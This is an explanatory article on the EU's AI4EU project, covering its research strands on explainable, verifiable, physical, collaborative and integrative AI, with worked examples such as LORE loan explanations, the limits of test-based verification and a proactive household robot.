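# AI4EU's research agenda: explainable, verifiable, physical, collaborative and integrative AI

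## The AI4EU project and its aim of human-centred AI

AI4EU was a European research project that ran from January 2019 to December 2021. It built the first version of the AI-on-demand platform, an online catalogue and toolset through which researchers, companies and public bodies can share AI resources, and pursued its own research agenda. The European Commission gave it EUR 20 million under Horizon 2020, the EU's research funding programme at the time. Thales, a French defence and electronics company, coordinated the work. The consortium had 79 members from 21 countries when it met in Barcelona for the launch on 10 January 2019, as Valpolini (2019) reported in *Launch of first European Artificial Intelligence platform coordinated by Thales*. *AI4EU*, a page by Barcelona Supercomputing Center, one of the members, gives 80.

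Much of the project lay outside research, including planned pilots with industry, EUR 3 million in funding for small firms and start-ups, an ethics observatory, and a Strategic Research and Innovation Agenda setting out priorities for Europe. By the end, the catalogue held 89 components, eight pilots had run and 41 firms had tried the platform, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's final report in the EU's database of research projects.

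Alessandro Saffiotti, a professor of computer science at Örebro University in Sweden, led the research. Its overall aim was human-centred AI, meaning AI that serves people, works with them and respects their values. The project divided this aim into five strands, and its overview, AI4EU's *AI Research in Europe*, defines each by something that current tools often fail to do:

- Explainable AI lets people understand the reasons behind a recommendation or decision.
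- Verifiable AI guarantees fundamental properties such as safety, privacy and security.
- Physical AI can interact with the physical world in which people live.
- Collaborative AI can share knowledge with people and take decisions jointly with them.
- Integrative AI combines different requirements and methods in one system.

The "different methods" of the last strand mostly belong to two families. Symbolic methods work with explicit facts, rules and logic that a person can read. Sub-symbolic methods, such as neural networks, learn numerical patterns from data and store what they have learned in a large set of numbers that mean little individually.

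Suppose a bank wants software to decide on mortgages. With a symbolic approach, it writes down a rule, for instance that customers should get the loan if the monthly payments stay below 30% of their expected income. With a sub-symbolic approach, it trains a neural network on its decisions of recent years. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) discusses both versions and notes that the network may have learned to treat similar customers alike, but it is hard to monitor that its decisions never differ by more than a set percentage from those in similar cases. The great advantage of the sub-symbolic approach is that nobody has to write the rules, which for some tasks, such as recognising a face, nobody knows how to do.

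### The argument for five properties

The reasoning in the project's overview comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI should benefit European society, industry and the economy while complying with European ethical values.
2. For that, AI systems need the five properties.
3. Current AI tools often lack them.
4. So European research should supply them.

The first premise is a political aim. The third was hard to dispute in 2019, when the most successful tools were neural networks whose output came without explanation. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is false if it means that every human-centred system needs all five properties.

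In Örebro University's *Örebro researcher leads research effort of EU initiative*, Saffiotti said that a system should be able to explain its decision, whether about a medical diagnosis or a bank loan, and that robots should be able to share people's surroundings without disturbing them. A medical adviser on a screen, unlike such a robot, needs no body. It may not need to be integrative either, because if one well-understood method gives good advice and good reasons, adding a second has no benefit.

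The problem is that the five research topics differ in kind. Explainability and verifiability are qualities a system has to varying degrees. Physical AI is an area of application, and integrative AI is a way of building systems that is worth the effort only for what it makes possible. Collaboration is also a quality, but it matters only when a person and a system share a task.

A good reply is that AI4EU said its five areas "arise from the application of AI in real-world scenarios". On that reading, the second premise is about the whole range of applications, not each system. A care robot has to work in a kitchen and a loan system has to give reasons for its decisions, and a research programme for a continent should provide for both. This claim is more sensible and saves most of the argument. But the list of areas now depends on evidence about which shortcomings occur in practice, and others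 may occur just as often. Unfairness is the obvious candidate, since a loan system can explain every refusal and keep its data secure while discriminating against half of the applicants.

### The seven requirements of trustworthy AI

A second European list did include fairness. In June 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body of advisers. The group issued *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018, about three weeks before AI4EU's launch, and the final text on 8 April 2019, after a consultation that drew more than 500 comments. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and the group spelled this out in seven requirements. AI4EU had settled on its five topics by its launch, so it could not have derived them from the final guidelines.

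The table below describes the requirements, based on *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the energy sector* (Pelekis, Karakolis and colleagues, 2024), and matches each to the nearest strand. The matching is an interpretation, not AI4EU's own.

| Requirement | What it covers | Nearest strand |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Informed decisions by users; a person who can oversee the system | Collaborative, in part |
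| Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability | Verifiable |
| Privacy and data governance | Protection and quality of data, control of access | Verifiable, for privacy |
| Transparency | Traceable data and decisions, explanations, telling users that they are dealing with AI | Explainable |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding bias, access for everyone, a say for stakeholders | None |
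| Societal and environmental well-being | Effects on the environment, health, society and democracy | None |
| Accountability | Audits, reporting of harm, redress | None |

"None" means only that no strand has the requirement as its subject. An auditor can still use explanations, and a verification method can check for fairness if someone defines it precisely enough. The three gaps all involve more than one system and one user, which are enough to judge whether an explanation is understandable. Discrimination shows up only across many decisions, and redress needs an institution that will hear a complaint. Physical and integrative AI match no requirement, as one would expect, because physical AI is a field of use and integrative AI is a way of building systems.

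### The ethics work beside the research

AI4EU gave these matters to a separate group of partners. Virginia Dignum, a professor at Umeå University in Sweden, led the task of developing methods and tools to handle them. In Hansson (2019), *Responsible AI will take lead in Europe*, Dignum said the project would produce "very concrete computational tools to guarantee ethics by design".

In the project's first year, the group tested whether companies could use the guidelines. The expert group had attached a trial checklist of 131 questions to them. Between late September and early November 2019, 13 interviewers, most of them from AI4EU partners, took the checklist to organisations of different types, sectors and countries. Theodorou (2022) reports the results in *Towards AI Governance*. The organisations broadly welcomed the guidelines and found the questions a good prompt for reflection. They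 also found the list too long, abstract and repetitive, and complained that it mixed questions about a whole company with questions about a single AI project. Every organisation interpreted the principles differently. Small firms asked for tools and guidance, while large firms asked for trained people.

According to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020), the expert group presented this revised checklist on 17 July 2020, after a pilot with more than 350 stakeholders. The Umeå team then made a much shorter version, mainly for applications shared through the AI4EU catalogue. Dignum, Nieves and colleagues (2021) set it out in *An abbreviated assessment list to support the Responsible Development and Use*. It has 15 questions, each worth zero, one or two points. The last asks whether users can contest a decision or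 demand that a human intervene. A clearly available process earns two points and a partial one earns one.

Dignum and colleagues map the 15 questions onto all seven requirements, including the three that have no strand, but the coverage is limited. Fairness has one question about fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, and one about accessibility, but neither covers whether anyone has measured how results differ between groups. The questions on societal and environmental well-being cover user support, alternatives to the AI system and openness of design, but not the environment. Even the robustness questions cover only data security, ease of removal and open-source code, so a system that is often wrong could get full marks. Dignum and colleagues acknowledge that a score reflects how well an organisation understands the issues and how much it cares about them. They add that it does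 not fully measure the quality of the system and is not evidence of legal compliance.

The Ethical Observatory, which the University of Venice and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center set up in 2019, mostly informed people and brought them together. *Ethical Observatory Report* (Cortés and Scantamburlo, 2021) counts 119 published items, from articles to lists of research centres. The Observatory used the short assessment list on 41 projects from AI4EU's open call and advised the researchers of the five strands on where the guidelines applied to their work.

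It also surveyed 4,000 people in eight countries in June 2021. About 60% approved of AI in general, though respondents were less comfortable with its use in recruitment (45%) than in a smart electricity meter (59%). Of the seven requirements, they prioritised privacy and data protection and ranked social and environmental impact low. This gives some support to AI4EU's choice of strands, but public concern may not be a good guide, since half of the respondents did not feel competent on the subject.

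The Observatory's publishing slowed drastically from early 2021 because of the move to a new version of the platform, and only three of the seven companies it invited to write about responsible innovation did so. The Observatory could draw attention to fairness and accountability, but it was not a research programme on them.

The Glass-Box method of Aler Tubella and colleagues, which AI4EU's grant helped to fund, came closer to that. It checks the inputs and outputs of an AI system without looking inside it. In the first stage, interpretation, designers and stakeholders break a value down into norms, using statements of the form "X counts as Y in context C". In a mortgage application, giving the bank only the information that the tax agency already has could count as respecting the customer's privacy. They then turn each norm into a requirement on inputs or outputs, in this case that nobody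 enters any other data. In the second stage, observation, formal verification, simulation or monitoring shows whether the system meets the requirements. Since the checks do not depend on how the system works, they can be used on a set of rules or a neural network.

Fairness is harder because it means several things. Aler Tubella and colleagues distinguish fairness between bank and customer, between one customer and another, and over time. For the first, they suggest the 30% rule. For the second, they suggest that customers in the same five-year age bracket whose monthly incomes differ by no more than $100 should get the same decision on loans that differ by no more than $5,000. They do not defend these figures, but want them to be explicit so that people can see how bias gets in. For example, if the bank compares expected income over ten years instead of one, it favours customers with permanent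 jobs.

The checks can also be too tight or too loose. A cap on mortgage interest at 1.5 times the central bank's rate works until that rate falls to zero, while a rate of two points above the central bank's may not guarantee much fairness. Comparing every decision with all earlier ones would apply fairness more literally but would be very inefficient.

Two of the method's creators later described its main weaknesses. In *Let it RAIN for Social Good*, Brännström, Theodorou and Dignum (2022) note that experts have to repeat the interpretation for each application and may reach different results, and that a focus on measurable requirements leaves out the organisation around the system. Their own framework, RAIN, stores norms for reuse. Each norm links a value, a group of stakeholders and a feature of the technology, so an application with that feature brings up the relevant norms. Some norms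 are checked with automatic tests and others by asking people questions. Each category's score is the worst score within it, so a developer cannot offset a serious failure with good marks on something trivial.

Critics of the European Commission's AI plans argued that the Commission wanted developers to work in a human-centred, safety-first way but had no methods to support the change. They said the plans set high-level criteria but gave little guidance on how to meet them, or on how to assess what happens when people and AI systems act together in daily life.

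AI4EU's work is a partial answer, and it does not amount to the tools that would "guarantee" ethics by design. The Glass-Box shows, step by step, how a value can be turned into something a machine can check, and the interviews show that AI4EU's staff knew how far the guidelines were from practice. But the mortgage case in the 2019 paper is an illustration, not a trial, and Aler Tubella and colleagues left both a formal language for the requirements and working implementations to later research. When one of the Observatory's working groups examined a real mortgage algorithm, at the Dutch bank de Volksbank, it used the ALTAI questionnaire. Monitoring inputs and outputs also reveals little about how a loan officer and a system work together, which was much of what the critics had in mind.

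Better methods would not settle whose values to build into AI. *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation*, a study of EU policy-making, finds that this question stayed open even after responsibility had passed to designers and other technical experts. With a Glass-Box, a bank has to write down whether it compares applicants on one year's income or ten. That is better than leaving the choice implicit in a neural network, but somebody still has to make it, and a temporary worker who is disadvantaged by it may have no say.

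## Explainable AI and verifiable AI

An explanation gives a person reasons for a decision, while verification shows that a property holds over a stated range of cases. Both are meant to help people trust a system, but a system can have either one without the other.

In *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues give an example of how software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend might explain a rating. The software rates a defendant as high risk because the defendant is black, is under 40 and has reoffended before, and it would give a lower rating to someone who was over 40 or white. A judge can understand these reasons, but they also show that the software discriminates by race, so it lacks a guarantee against racial discrimination that most people would want.

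A system can also be verifiable without being explainable. Suppose a bank promises never to charge more than two percentage points above the central bank's rate. It can add a line of code that lowers any higher rate from its neural network to the cap. Anyone who reads that line can verify that the promise holds for every possible customer, but the line doesn't explain why one customer pays 4% and her neighbour pays 3%.

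### Reasons for a refused loan

AI4EU's research on explanation included work by a group in Pisa. In the lecture slides *Explainable AI* (September 2019), Giannotti and Pedreschi defined the field as the study of methods to "produce or complement AI models" so that people can understand both their internal logic and their results. These methods either build a model that people can read, such as a short list of rules, or add explanations to one that they cannot read.

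Whether an explanation is understandable depends on who receives it. Giannotti and Pedreschi conclude that no explanation suits everyone, because a customer wants to know whether the decision was fair and what would change it, an engineer whether the system works as designed, and a regulator whether it complies with the rules. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2019) include the audience in their definition of explainable AI in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey partly funded by AI4EU's grant. They call an AI explainable if it gives a particular audience enough detail, or good enough reasons, to make the way it works "clear or easy to understand". STARTS (2025), an EU programme linking technology and the arts, still used this definition in a masterclass.

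The Pisa group's best-known method is LORE (local rule-based explanations), which Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) described in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* before AI4EU began. LORE works without access to a model's internals, by submitting cases and observing the answers. It relies on the idea that the boundary between acceptance and refusal may be very complicated overall but is probably simple near any one case.

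The journal version works through a refused loan. The applicant is a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 and no car. LORE then takes these steps:

1. It varies the case. Starting from identical copies of the application, it swaps values between copies and replaces some at random, over ten generations, keeping the copies that score best.
2. It submits the invented applicants to the bank's model and records whether each would get the loan.
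3. It fits a decision tree, which is a flow chart of simple questions, to these answers.
4. It follows the real applicant through the tree and reads off the reason for the refusal: aged 25 or under, a clerk, and an income of 900 or less.
5. It looks at every path that ends in a loan and keeps those that would require the fewest changes.

The score in the first step decides which invented applicants are useful. For the real applicant *x* and a copy *z*, it is

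score(*z*) = [same decision] + (1 − *d*(*x*, *z*)) − [*z* = *x*]

where each bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false, and *d* is the distance between the two applicants on a scale from 0 to 1. A copy that gets the same decision scores at least 1, and more the closer it is to the original. The last term takes a point off exact duplicates, which would teach the tree nothing. LORE then runs the search again with "different decision" in the first bracket, so that the tree learns from applicants on both sides of the line.

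In the example, four paths lead to a loan. Two require one change, either earning more than 900 or being an employer instead of a clerk. The others require two, such as being over 25 and owning a car, so LORE drops them. The "smallest change" is therefore the one with the fewest conditions, regardless of effort. For example, earning another 101 counts the same as becoming an employer. Guidotti and colleagues also point out that some changes are useless as advice, because people cannot get younger or change their race.

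They tested the journal version on three datasets about people: census records with incomes, US defendants, and German borrowers. On each dataset they trained three types of opaque model and compared LORE with LIME, an earlier method that explains a decision by giving each feature a weight. One measure was how often the simple imitation gave the same answer as the model on the case being explained. LORE's imitation did so in 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and model. LORE was clearly better than LIME in six of the nine combinations, about equal in two and clearly worse in one.

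### From single decisions to a whole model

LORE can explain why a bank refused one applicant, but an auditor wants to know how the bank's model treats all applicants. In *GLocalX*, Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021) tried to explain the whole model by merging local rules, which each explain a single decision. Five EU grants, including AI4EU's, funded this work.

GLocalX starts with one LORE rule for each record. It measures the similarity of two sets of rules as the number of records both cover divided by the number at least one covers, and tries to merge the most similar pair. Where rules agree, it relaxes them. For example, "deny office clerks aged 50 or over" and "deny anyone aged 40 or over" become a single rule for everyone aged 40 or over. Where rules conflict, it keeps the one that imitates the model better and restricts the other to cases the first does not cover. It accepts a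 merger only if a combined score for faithfulness and simplicity does not get worse. When no merger passes, it stops and discards the weakest rules.

The main measure is fidelity, the share of new cases in which the rules produce the same output as the model. On the census data, five rules matched a neural network in 91.2% of cases. An ordinary decision tree matched it in 91.7%, but used 1,068 rules. The set of five is much easier for people to read and discuss.

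The result on the German credit dataset was much weaker. Two rules matched the model in 78.6% of cases. About 70% of the borrowers are good risks, so a single rule that called everyone a good risk might have matched the model almost as often.

Setzu and colleagues also print the six rules that they extracted from a model of reoffending, which matched the model's predictions in 86% of cases. As printed, the rules predict that men under 45 with four or more prior offences will not reoffend, and that people who have spent little time in prison will. The labels are probably swapped, because in a table in the same paper the group predicted to reoffend averages almost ten prior offences. This is a decent argument for short explanations, since a reader can spot such an error in six rules but would have little chance of spotting it in a tree of several hundred.

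### Plausible but unfaithful explanations

An explanation can sound right and still be wrong about the model. LORE draws its explanations from a tree that imitates the model. In the worst of the nine combinations, the tree's answer differed from the model's on about one in ten of the decisions it was supposed to explain. LORE can easily detect these cases by comparing the two answers, and can then withhold the explanation.

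A tree that gives the same answer as the model for different reasons is harder to detect, because fidelity measures only whether the answers match. *CFIRE* (2025), which describes a newer method for merging local explanations into rules, starts by observing that different explainers give different explanations for the same prediction. Sometimes this is harmless, since an applicant can be both too young and too poor. But if one explanation points to income and another to savings, the applicant needs to know which to increase.

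A good way to check an explanation is to test it on the model. Guidotti and colleagues do this in the 2018 version of LORE by creating a fictional applicant with the suggested change and checking whether the model's decision flips. If an income of 901 gets the loan, the advice is sound, at least for an otherwise identical applicant and until the bank changes its model. This test gives the applicant most of what they need, but it cannot show what goes on inside the model, which an engineer looking for a fault needs to know.

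A more radical answer is to get rid of the opaque model. Setzu and colleagues used their rules to predict the real outcomes. On the census data, the rules were right 79.2% of the time on average, compared with 80.1% for the opaque models. On reoffending, the рules were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 67.3%. If a bank can predict about as well with eight readable rules as with a neural network, it seems to have little reason to keep the network and explain it.

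This option is less realistic for images or free text, where nobody has found a short list of rules that works. The Pisa group continued in that direction with money from the European Research Council, which also part-funded GLocalX. According to the project's final report on CORDIS, *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*, the group had extended LORE to images, time series and medical records by September 2025. The group also studied trust in explanations with more than 200 health professionals. Such studies matter because a rule that is faithful to the model doesn't help a doctor who misreads it.

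Newer EU projects address systems that are even harder to explain. HaDEA's *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026) describes AIXPERT, which is funded under Horizon Europe, the successor to Horizon 2020. It is developing a platform of AI agents intended to make different types of model explainable, with planned uses in areas such as recruitment and healthcare. LORE explains one yes-or-no answer about a row in a table, whereas an agent that reads documents and takes fifty steps leaves much more to explain, and it is much less clear what would count as a "nearby" case.

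### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian

Engineers have verified trains, aircraft and medical devices for decades. AI4EU's *A Simple Guide to Verifiable AI*, edited by Jacques Robin and Florian Zimmermann in June 2020, describes the usual procedure. Engineers specify, preferably mathematically, how a system should behave in every situation it may meet. They break this behaviour into smaller parts and verify at each step, often with automatic tools, that the parts still add up to the whole. They document everything for an outside agency to audit, and the system does not enter service until the agency certifies it.

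In a simple case, the specification is that no train door opens while the train is moving. Engineers might split it into three parts: the sensor detects movement, the controller keeps the lock closed whenever the sensor detects movement, and the lock holds. The controller has a limited number of possible states, so a program can check every one.

The specification that a car must not hit pedestrians is easy to write in English, but the car's camera produces pixels, so somebody has to define a pedestrian in pixels. Robin and Zimmermann list people the definition would have to include: someone walking, someone in a wheelchair, a running child, a person on an electric unicycle and a skater in a low squat. These people's outlines have very little in common, so "pedestrian" is hard to define, and "crossing the road" is no easier.

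Developers get around this by collecting a large number of labelled images and training a network on them. The images take the place of the specification, but unlike a specification, they don't cover every case. Good results on them therefore don't prove that the network will classify the next image correctly. Robin and Zimmermann note that such systems have misread street signs after a small part of the sign had lost its paint or been sprayed over.

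Even with perfect recognition, the car would still have to predict behaviour from moving images. A human driver who sees someone walking briskly towards the kerb, wearing headphones and staring at a phone, expects that person to step into the road. The car has to make the same kind of prediction quickly, because if it takes two more seconds to choose between braking and swerving, it may be too late for either to work.

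Engineers can still verify parts of the car with traditional methods. For example, they can prove that the controller brakes if the camera system reports a pedestrian ahead. *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope* (2025) describes this as a common design, with a formally verified core surrounded by learned components that handle messy input. It argues that complete guarantees are possible only in tightly bounded worlds. This is a conjecture, but the pedestrian example supports it. More powerful software for finding proofs would not help much here, because the statement to prove is missing.

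### How many trials are enough

If proof is impossible, developers can count failures. Suppose that a detector misses a pedestrian with probability *p* in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, testers need so many clean trials that a detector with a rate of *p* would manage them at most 5% of the time:

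(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. To show that the detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 trials without a miss. If the detector misses once, they need about 47,000 trials in total.

The two assumptions are harder to meet than the number of trials. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 30,000 in under 17 minutes, but they are far from independent, since most show the same people on the same street. The trials also have to represent real use. A detector tested only in sunny weather may fail in snow, however many trials it has passed.

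Even a representative sample can hide a serious fault. Suppose that one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, and that the detector misses one wheelchair user in ten but no other pedestrians. Its overall miss rate is 1 in 10,000, which may look acceptable even though the detector is far too unreliable for people in wheelchairs. To rule this out, testers have to set a separate limit on the miss rate for wheelchair users and run enough trials with them to check it.

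Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) set similar conditions for certification in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*. They require a precise statistical definition of where the system will operate, minimum performance levels that depend on the risk, and a test on independent samples from that setting. They report that developers often define the setting badly, let test data leak into training, neglect biases or fail to check whether conditions have changed since the test. Many of the team work for the Austrian certification company TÜV Austria or its joint venture, which sell such audits, so they have an interest in the view that AI can be certified. But a developer might prefer not to find the faults they list. They also note that the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, still had no detailed procedure for assessing compliance.

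Robin and Zimmermann open their guide by asking why there are no self-driving cars on the streets. They answer that nobody can yet verify that the AI in them is as safe as an average human driver. The question soon went out of date when Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. Waymo later expanded to other US cities. It limited the service to particular areas and collected evidence by driving, without needing to define a pedestrian in pixels.

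People die on US roads at a rate of roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Injuries are much more common, so a company can compare injury rates far sooner. Both comparisons apply only to the places where the cars have driven, and when the software changes, it is unclear how much of the old record still counts.

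### Testing with deliberate faults

Trials show how often a system fails but reveal less about what happens after a failure. The latter was closer to the interests of the University of Coimbra in Portugal, which worked on verifiable AI with partners in Germany, Sweden and France. Coimbra's project page says the aim was to find out how to assure safety and security in AI-based systems. The budget was EUR 100,000, or 0.5% of AI4EU's total, which was too little to expect a solution to the pedestrian problem.

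The page lists a 2019 conference paper by Robin, several Coimbra researchers and others on a "self-certifiable" architecture for critical systems that use probabilistic logic. Such logic combines probabilities with explicit rules that an auditor can read, which a neural network does not provide. But somebody has to write or learn those rules, which was the original difficulty in recognising people in images.

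Coimbra's researchers also developed *ucXception*, a practical tool that AI4EU's catalogue lists under verifiable AI. It injects faults that imitate software bugs and hardware failures into a running system, and engineers observe whether the system detects the fault, isolates it and recovers. In a driverless car, they might corrupt part of the memory that holds the neural network and see whether the car detects the fault and stops safely. This testing is useful, and it can start long before cars have driven millions of miles. But it tests only how a system responds to faults, and a network that mistakes a squatting skater for a bin may be working exactly as its developers built it.

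When AI4EU ended, the wider field was still far from being able to guarantee that AI systems were correct. At a workshop in early 2022, Pattabiraman, Vieira and Elnozahy (2022) said in *AI and Dependability* that machine learning was already in use in safety-critical systems with "very little guarantees on correctness, formal or otherwise". In a talk on the international technical report on AI and functional safety, Cinque, De Simone and colleagues (2026) said that the report still had not closed the gap between safety standards and AI. The report does set out when AI may form part of a safety function and what evidence developers can offer, including statistical evaluation and fault injection.

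The EU has since asked researchers to work on explanation and reliability together. CORDIS's *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)*, a Horizon Europe call for proposals, is for work on systems that explain their conclusions meaningfully to the user and indicate when they have reached their operating limits. For example, a car that could recognise its limits would slow down when it met something unfamiliar. Developers would then have to show that it does so reliably, which is difficult because "unfamiliar" is about as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian".

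## Physical, collaborative and integrative AI

AI4EU had a separate strand for physical AI. Its *A simple guide to Physical AI*, edited by João Paulo Costeira and Pedro Lima in June 2020, defines physical AI as AI for problems that involve direct interaction with the physical world. The system may observe the world through sensors, change it with motors and other devices, or do both. A driverless car, for example, has trouble with pedestrians partly because it has to find them with a camera. A bank's loan software avoids this kind of problem because it receives an applicant's age and income as numbers on a form.

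### Chess programs and pollution sensors

Costeira and Lima exclude a chess program if a person moves the pieces and reports the position to it. Such a program knows exactly where every piece is, and its moves have exactly the effects that the rules of chess prescribe. With a camera and a robot arm, it would become physical AI, even if it played no better. It would then face three kinds of uncertainty:

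- Noisy data: in poor light, the camera may mistake a bishop for a pawn.
- Incomplete data: the arm may hide half of the board.
- Uncertain effects of actions: the arm may knock over the queen while reaching for a rook.

Physical AI doesn't have to involve robots. Another of the guide's examples is a network of small pollution sensors on a city's electric cars. Software turns the readings into a pollution map, which can help people with asthma avoid bad areas or help the city decide which roads to close. The system still has to deal with the physical world, where the data are noisy, most streets have no sensor at any given moment, and closing a road may just move the traffic elsewhere.

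AI4EU ran a similar pilot in Trondheim, Norway, with fixed sensors, mostly at schools and kindergartens. According to AI4EU NCP@Portugal's *Portugal & Friends 4 AI*, Costeira's team in Lisbon built on this pilot and the physical AI strand. A cheap sensor costs EUR 1,000 to 2,000, compared with EUR 40,000 to 80,000 for an official one, according to *From a Low-Cost Air Quality Sensor Network to Decision Support Services* (Veiga, Munch-Ellingsen and colleagues, 2021).

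The cheap sensors greatly underestimated pollution, and humidity distorted their readings. Veiga and colleagues corrected the readings with a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. They trained it at a station where a cheap sensor stood within two metres of an official one, using the cheap sensor's readings and the weather to predict the official reading. The correction also worked well at a second station that was not in the training data. Weather data from a station up to five kilometres away were more useful than the sensors' own thermometers, which gave faulty readings up to a quarter of the time. But the data covered only about 100 days in one winter, so it is unclear how well the correction would work in summer.

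Incomplete data caused as much trouble as noise. When the team estimated pollution at an official station from the nearest low-cost sensor, the estimates were worse than always assuming the average. A model that used the whole network did much better. The city wanted such forecasts partly to decide when to clean the streets. A forecast of dust doesn't show how much of it cleaning will remove, and Veiga and colleagues left the effects of the city's decisions to a planned simulation.

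The guide's definition leaves some cases unclear. Software that reads X-rays works with sensor data, but it also links a doctor to an archive, much like the financial adviser that Costeira and Lima exclude because it only deals with a database. The three uncertainties are probably a better test than the presence of a sensor, and X-ray software is subject to at least two of them.

Robots have changed the most since the guide came out, because general-purpose models can now control them. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, for example, turn camera images and plain-language instructions into movements, so engineers no longer have to program every movement. How reliable a robot must be depends on its job. A failure rate of one in 25 may be tolerable in a factory, where someone can pick up a dropped part, but it would not be in a hospital, where Costeira and Lima envisage robots delivering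 medicine.

European funders now use the term "physical AI" mainly for robots. CORDIS's *Accelerating Physical AI* describes a 2026 challenge by the European Innovation Council, which funds new technology. The challenge is for prototypes in disaster response, automated laboratories or robot assistance, none of which would cover a pollution map. It also aims to make Europe less dependent on foreign suppliers.

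### Working towards the same goal

AI4EU's *A simple guide to Collaborative AI* describes collaboration as a special type of coordination. Two drivers who meet at a junction coordinate, but they have separate destinations and don't need to know each other's abilities. Collaborators must also share a goal and understand each partner's role and abilities.

A factory robot that stops when a worker comes near is only coordinating with the worker. To help the worker build a gearbox, the robot has to assess how far the assembly has got, observe what the worker is doing, predict that the cover goes on next, anticipate the need for four screws, and fetch them. The guide requires all five abilities.

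A chatbot that only answers requests does not qualify as collaborative AI. If someone asks it for a leek recipe, its answer serves the common goal of making dinner, and it may understand the request perfectly. But it observes only the text, so it won't notice that there are no leeks in the house, and it does nothing until the next message arrives. Örebro University made the same criticism of most AI systems and robots when describing a research project for 2022 to 2025, saying that they could only react to requests or events.

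The failure comes from how people set up the chatbot, not necessarily from the model. The same model could point out the missing leeks if it had access to a shopping list and were allowed to send the first message. The user would still have to understand what the model can and cannot do, and improving the model alone cannot ensure that.

The EU's record of the project's papers, CORDIS's *A European AI On Demand Platform and Ecosystem*, includes a 2020 study by Oscar Thorn, Peter Knudsen and Alessandro Saffiotti on improvised robot dance. Improvised dance suits this definition well because a partner must act without waiting for requests.

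### A robot that helps a hiker pack

Jasmin Grosinger of Örebro University works on proactive robots, which act on their own initiative. *Two ways to make your robot proactive* (Buyukgoz, Grosinger and colleagues, 2022) combines two methods in a simulated household. Saffiotti co-authored the paper, and AI4EU's *Proactive communication in social robots* presents the work on the AI-on-demand platform. However, two other EU grants funded the work, so it does not count as AI4EU research.

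One method lets a robot recognise what a person intends to do. The four possible goals are hiking, going for a walk, watching television and reading, and each takes four steps. For hiking, the person needs a backpack, a compass and a water bottle, and then has to go outside. The robot assumes that people are rational and picks the goal with the fewest steps left. At breakfast the four goals are tied, so it does nothing. Once the person has taken the backpack, hiking needs three more steps and the others still need four, so the robot fetches the water bottle.

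The other method ignores intentions and compares situations. A designer gives each situation a desirability from 0 to 1, and the robot scores an immediate action as

score = min(1 − desirability now, benefit of acting)

where the benefit is the desirability of the worst situation that the action could lead to. An action therefore scores highly only if things are bad now and would be good afterwards. With dirty dishes in the kitchen, desirability is 0.6, so cleaning them scores 0.4. To deal with future dangers, the robot replaces "now" with the worst situation that may be coming. Being outdoors in hail has a desirability of 0, so a warning scores 1.

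To combine the methods, Buyukgoz and colleagues treat an unfulfilled intention as something undesirable, which puts both kinds of action on one scale. Fetching the bottle then scores 0.5 and beats the dishes. The three versions of the robot behave as follows:

| Situation | Intentions only | Predictions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack taken, dishes dirty | Fetches the water bottle | Cleans the dishes | Fetches the water bottle |
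| Rain or hail two steps away | Tells the hiker to set off | Warns of hail | Warns of hail |

In this example, the robot that considers only intentions sends its owner out into the hail, and the one that considers only predictions never packs anything useful. The robot that combines both is clearly better, but its choices depend on numbers that the designers picked. If they had rated dirty dishes as slightly less desirable, the robot would have cleaned the kitchen first. Buyukgoz and colleagues ran the example with text input and output, without a physical robot or real users.

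Testing with real users matters here because unwanted help is annoying. Buyukgoz and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred a robot shopping assistant that showed a medium level of initiative to one that showed a high or low level. In *Anticipation and Proactivity*, a study of robots handing over objects, Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu found that 24 volunteers could tell an anticipatory robot from a proactive one, although researchers often treat the two as the same.

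The EU has continued to fund the subject. CORDIS's *Collaborative intelligence*, a 2024 Horizon Europe call, requires "quantitatively proven improvement" in how well people and machines collaborate, as well as experts in the social sciences or humanities. Both requirements are sensible, because it is easy to build a robot that helps a simulated hiker.

### Rules for a traffic light

AI4EU's *A simple guide to Integrative AI* sets the goal of combining AI methods so that they make up for each other's weaknesses. Its definition covers almost any mixture of different methods. In one example, a learned model imitates a slow simulation of an epidemic so that an optimisation program can quickly search for the best containment measures. In another example, involving traffic lights, the benefit of combining methods is safety.

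Suppose lanes A and B cross. A neural network has learned from experience which lane should get the green light, and at each step it gives each lane a score. Two rules limit what it can do:

- Crossing rule: A and B never have green at the same time.
- Waiting rule: each lane gets green at least once in any five steps. (The guide leaves the time span open, so the five is only for illustration.)

A program discards every action that would break a rule and takes the highest-scoring action that remains. If A is a busy road that scores 0.9 at every step and B scores 0.1, A gets the first four steps. B must get the fifth, whatever the scores, because giving it to A would break a rule.

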